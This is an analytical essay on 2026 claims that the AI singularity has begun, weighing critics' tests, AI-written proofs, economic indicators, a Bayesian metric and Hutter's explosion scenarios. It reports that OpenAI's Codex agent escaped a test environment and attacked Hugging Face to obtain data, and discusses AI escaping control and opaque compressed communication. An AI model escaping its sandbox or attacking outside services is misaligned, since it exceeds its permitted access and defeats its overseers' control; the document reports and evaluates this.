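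Uncertainty about when AI will succeed doesn't by itself make success soon unlikely. In 1977 John McCarthy said that the conceptual breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years". Suppose a sceptic applies this range from today. If every year in it is equally likely, the chance of success within the next 20 years is 3%. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years gets the same chance as 50 to 100, it is 30%. McCarthy's range doesn't favor either assumption, so a sceptic who prefers the lower figure needs a further argument for it.

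## Claims in 2026 that the singularity has begun

Between May and July 2026, three of the best-known people in AI said that the singularity was near or had already begun. Unlike forecasts, claims about the present can be checked without waiting for a deadline, but these are hard to check because the speakers meant different things by "singularity" and news reports disagree about what they said and when.

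### What Hassabis, Altman and Musk said

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's I/O conference on May 19, 2026, by saying that people looking back would realize "that we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (*Demis Hassabis said this might be the 'foothills of the singularity.' What?*, 2026). Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, shortened this to "We're at the foothills of the singularity". The shortened version turns a prediction about what people will later conclude into a claim about the present.

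Hassabis explained the line twice that week. A few hours after the keynote, he told Albergotti that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". At Stanford, according to a transcript that McDowell (2026) published in June, he described it as the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. His evidence was that AI agents were starting to do useful work, coding was going well, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up, though he added that much work remained. The claim is fairly modest because it puts human-level AI a few years away.

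Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on the podcast *Relentless*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* omits "like", which makes an offhand remark sound more like an announcement. It dates the episode to Friday, while ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) gives Saturday, July 25. Saturday is probably right, since Quiroz-Gutierrez says the interview came out over the weekend.

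Altman had already used the word in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" (quoted in Maginative, *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*). He also described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to Fortune (2025). His singularity is therefore a long period of gradual change, during which people stay in control and daily life seems normal, whereas Vinge's could arrive within days of the first superhuman machine.

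Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X. He seems to have made the claim before Altman, though Quiroz-Gutierrez describes him as joining a debate that Altman had started. 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, a Chinese report from July 26, dates his post three days earlier, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says he had been making the argument since January. Axios also quotes a fuller version from about the end of July: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

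Musk was replying to a list of recent events, which 华尔街见闻 reproduces:

- On April 14, Anthropic announced that its Project Glasswing had found a large number of unknown security flaws in software.
- On the same day came progress on a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers.
- On May 20, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.
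- On July 20 came a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra.
- On July 21, OpenAI's Codex agent escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

The list is good evidence for the first half of Musk's statement, that AI is superhuman at many things, but the second half doesn't follow from it. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and none of the five events shows whether AI is improving itself or whether progress has become too fast to follow.

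By the third-quarter earnings calls, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were saying "superintelligence" where they used to say "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (November 1).

### The tests that critics applied

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. That is true of Altman and Musk, but Hassabis had given a definition in May. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus then tests the claim against each of the usual meanings. People can still switch AI off, so progress has not escaped human control. They have not merged with computers, which Kurzweil expected them to do, and Marcus thinks they can still see some way into the future. This is a sensible way to handle an undefined claim, because if it fails on every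 common meaning, it doesn't matter which one the speaker intended.

Marcus also points out that companies are rehiring people after boasting that AI had replaced them. That is evidence against full automation, but it is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few laboratories while other companies were still hiring.

For Good's meaning, a machine far beyond any person, Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage (2024), in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set these among them:

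- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-caliber books, with little or no human help
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays, on the same condition
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, on the same condition
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

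The other four are about understanding a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies without made-up facts, and learning a new video game. By Marcus's count in the summer of 2026, AI could do no more than two of the ten.

When Marcus and Brundage announced the bet, at odds of 10:1, a reader objected that the tasks demand more than human-level intelligence, because hardly anyone can win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. That is a good reason not to use the list as a test of AGI. The list can still be used to test Altman's and Musk's claims, because Good's machine has to far surpass the cleverest people, and a machine that failed eight of these tasks would fall well short of that.

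Other critics focused on the Hugging Face attack. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blames OpenAI for failing to isolate the test properly. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he says that engineers build such secure environments all the time, and mentions one that he and colleagues designed for confidential data in Britain's National Health Service. Marcus likewise thinks that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. They may be right, and weak isolation would make the escape less impressive. But even an escape from a well-secured test would not have shown self-improvement, because the models were trying to get data that would help them complete a test that people had set.

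Crowcroft's better argument is about feedback. He accepts that AI is slowly taking over most of the work of improving AI, but says that using tools to make better tools dates back to flint tools and, in computing, to compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. This rightly makes the question how much AI speeds up its own improvement. Compilers never made the next compiler arrive much sooner, so a forecaster has to show that AI is different. The estimates from autumn 2026 range from no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind to about 1.7-fold at Anthropic.

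Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape control, set its own goals and sustain itself. In July AI had done only the first, and OpenAI was still able to shut the models down. Jackson's test seems to measure independence from human control rather than growth in intelligence. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and a docile machine that designed ever better successors on request would fail the test even during an intelligence explosion.

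| Who | What a singularity requires | Reached by summer 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | For Good's meaning, at least the level of the best people on ten hard tasks | No, two at most |
| Jackson | AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and sustains itself | No |
| Anil Seth, neuroscientist at Sussex | AI that is "good at everything" and changes everything | No |
| University of Sydney | Repeated self-improvement and more than human intelligence | No |
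| Yaniv Romano, engineer at the Technion | AI that solves problems better than people do | Possibly |

Nobody in the table disputes what happened at Hugging Face or which conjectures were resolved. Romano's verdict differs from the others mainly because his test is easier to meet. In The Jerusalem Post he cites a mathematical problem that ChatGPT solved and that a person without advanced training could not have solved, which is a low standard for a singularity.

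Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* that two South African experts agreed on the test but disagreed about whether AI had met it. Agreeing on the test is still progress, because their remaining disagreement is about AI itself rather than the definition of the singularity.

In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that AI systems cannot learn continually. He compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Axios reports that people still choose the goals of AI research.

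### Whether people could recognize it at the time

Seth thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight. He says things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you" from any point on an exponential curve. A sense of living at a critical moment is therefore bad evidence that the moment is critical.

The arithmetic supports him, because a quantity that doubles every year will rise over the next five years by 31 times its present value, while over the past five years it rose by only 0.97 times that value. The coming change therefore looks 32 times as large as the past change. The same comparison made a century earlier or later also gives 32, so the ratio can't show that any particular date is special.

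Altman made almost the same remark in his 2025 essay, where he wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He meant to reassure readers that people would find the change manageable. But he also called progress "one smooth curve", and no point on a smooth exponential is special enough to justify his claim on the podcast that "This is the moment."

Seth's argument doesn't show that hindsight would help. A historian in 2050 looking back along the same exponential would see 2026 as part of the flat stretch, and would have no more reason to pick it out than people had at the time. Hindsight helps if growth turns out to have another shape, such as an S-curve, where growth is fastest at one point that people can find once progress has slowed. Hindsight is unnecessary if someone has fixed the threshold in advance. For example, people knew on the day Deep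 Blue beat Kasparov that a computer had beaten the world chess champion.

Hassabis's "foothills" statement is hard to assess. He said at Stanford that he was thinking of how things would look ten years later, so it cannot be proved wrong before about 2036. Even then, the answer would depend on what people count as foothills. Marcus, who rejects the claims of Altman and Musk, calls Hassabis's wording "safer", which is true partly because Hassabis claimed less.

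### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI has since produced much stronger evidence than the list Musk was answering. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. The determinant, a similar quantity, needs only polynomially many.

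These results clearly pass Romano's test within mathematics. They compare models with the best mathematicians, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for generations, rather than with an untrained person. In July, Romano had also warned that models can generate thousands of results that would take experts years to check, and he feared that this burden would keep growing. The new results ease this problem because both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. No equivalent program exists for business strategy or medicine.

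Marcus's count probably needs revising too. The Riemann proof is a reasonable candidate for a Nobel-caliber discovery, depending on how much help people gave, and the Lean versions are partial evidence that AI can turn ordinary proofs into checkable ones. If neither task was among the two he had already conceded, the total rises to at most four. The status of the tasks involving screenplays, books and legal briefs has not changed.

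Even a specific mathematical test can be hard to score. One of Cotra's predictions in January 2026 was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by the summer she had decided the prediction was wrong, but then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

The proofs rule out some older reasons for doubting AI, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written, or found one without long and accurate reasoning. This much mathematical talent is a fair sign of other abilities in a person, but a weaker one in a model. A good mathematician could probably learn to design AI evaluations, but METR's staff found nothing they could use in the evaluations that models designed that autumn.

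News about solved problems also leaves out the failures. A system with a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 famous problems would solve about ten and fail on about 990, but most of the news coverage would be about the ten. Such a system would still be astonishing, but its successes would not show that it could solve whatever problem came next, including designing its successor.

Not every great theorem speeds up AI research. VP ≠ VNP means that a fast method does not exist, so engineers cannot use it to build anything. The proofs therefore show that AI has surpassed people in part of mathematics, but not that it has become better at improving AI.

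### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus suggested looking for a singularity in economic statistics. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how easily computers and information can replace other inputs, such as human labor. If they replace labor easily, firms will use more of them as they get cheaper, and growth will accelerate. Otherwise the economy will depend increasingly on whatever machines can't do.

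A standard economic model shows why income shares are a useful test. Suppose machines receive a third of national income, and their effective quantity then rises a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. If machines replace workers easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the machines' share rises to 83%. If they replace workers poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), it falls to 0.5%, because machines are now abundant and the supply of workers limits output. A steadily rising share is therefore a sign that runaway growth is possible, and a falling share is a sign that it isn't.

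Nordhaus used several economic indicators. Productivity growth was not accelerating, which was evidence against a singularity. Capital's share of income had been rising, as expected if one were approaching, but only slowly. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate ChatGPT, so they don't bear on the claims of 2026, but anyone can apply the same tests to new figures without first defining intelligence.

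The disadvantage of these economic tests is that their results come late. Hassabis said at Stanford that he is "a little bit astounded" by economists who ask where AI shows up in GDP, because he expects it to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. The economists are right to ask, since a change that large must eventually appear in the accounts. But the gains from electricity took decades to appear in factories, and an intelligence explosion inside one company might be well under way before productivity figures moved. Economic tests could confirm that the gradual singularity Altman describes had happened, but they would probably be too late to warn of the intelligence explosion Good described.

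### A formal metric for the singularity

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) propose what they call the first metric for how near the singularity is. The metric gives 0.834, and they conclude that AGI has an 83% probability of arriving.

They list nine classes of ability and start each at 50%. They then take seven milestones, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go, and judge how strongly each one supports each class. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these judgments into new probabilities. The figures in their table fit this version of it:

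new probability = p × old / (p × old + (1 − p) × (1 − old))

Here p is the assigned chance of seeing the milestone if the hypothesis is true, and 1 − p is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If p is 0.5, seeing the milestone doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis.

For problem solving, Deep Blue has a p of 0.85, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.85. The next milestone, a DeepMind program that learned to play the Atari game Breakout on its own, has a p of 0.8, so the probability becomes 0.85 × 0.8 / (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2) = 0.68/0.71, or 0.958. AlphaGo then raises it to 0.992, and after the remaining milestones it is almost 1.

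| Class of ability | After Deep Blue | After AlphaGo | After all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining abilities into a higher intelligence | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Problem solving | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Learning | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Creativity | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Seeking purposes | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reasoning | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Taking the initiative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Resolving apparent contradictions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
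| Resolving ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The theorem is correct, but all the information comes from the values of p, which Lara and colleagues chose themselves. Someone who thinks that Deep Blue would have beaten Kasparov whether or not AGI is possible would give it 0.5, and someone who thinks this of every milestone would end where they started, at 50%. The paper itself cites the mathematician George Pólya's principle that confirming a result nobody would doubt even if the hypothesis were false adds almost no support for the hypothesis. A computer winning at chess by brute-force search is a good example of such a result.

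Some of the values also break the paper's own rules. A working system can raise the probability to at most 0.75 unless it solves its problem completely, for instance by finding an optimal strategy for chess. Deep Blue found no such strategy, yet the paper gives it 0.85 for problem solving. The class for combining abilities ends at 0.92, although the paper concludes that AI still lacked a way to combine its separate abilities.

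The 83% figure also depends on the choice to average the classes. If AGI needs all nine abilities and their probabilities are independent, one should multiply them instead, which gives 14%. Leaving out the two classes that have no evidence raises the average to 93%.

The metric also responds strangely to new evidence. Adding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a generous p of 0.95 for problem solving, creativity and reasoning, would raise the average by only about 0.0005, because these classes are already close to 1. When IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the average rose by 0.014, about 25 times as much.

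Because the calculation is explicit, readers can at least find these problems, which they can't do with the statement "We are in the Singularity." The result summarizes Lara and colleagues' opinions about seven milestones. It doesn't measure how close machines are to AGI, and it gives no date, as they acknowledge.

### What outsiders could see

All these tests assume that an intelligence explosion would leave traces that people could recognize. Hutter doubts this. He imagines an "inward explosion," in which a society of intelligent programs runs faster and faster on a fixed amount of matter. At first, people could record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. If the society lived through one year of history in the first calendar year, two in the second, four in the third and so on, it would have 1,023 years of history after a decade, of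 which people watching at normal speed would have seen ten.

The records might also stop making sense. Programs have good reasons to compress their information, for example to save memory. Compression removes predictable patterns, so a perfectly compressed message looks random to anyone who can't decompress it. A very intelligent society might therefore look like noise from outside. Hutter thinks the programs could give people information slowly enough for them to absorb it, but a human brain has a limited capacity, so people would eventually be unable to tell that intelligence was still increasing.

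He also describes an outward explosion, in which the programs convert more and more matter into computers. People could hardly fail to notice this, because they would be competing with the machines for resources and losing, though they might still be unable to tell how intelligent the machines had become.

Hutter's argument is a reason not to rely on an obvious signal at the peak of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't support the 2026 claims that the singularity has begun. He expects outsiders to see faster thinking, and possibly rising intelligence, up to a certain point. Today's systems are well short of that point, since people still choose their research goals and read their results. People can also check some results without following the thinking that produced them. For example, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof in the same way regardless of its author's intelligence,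 but the result doesn't show how intelligent the author is.
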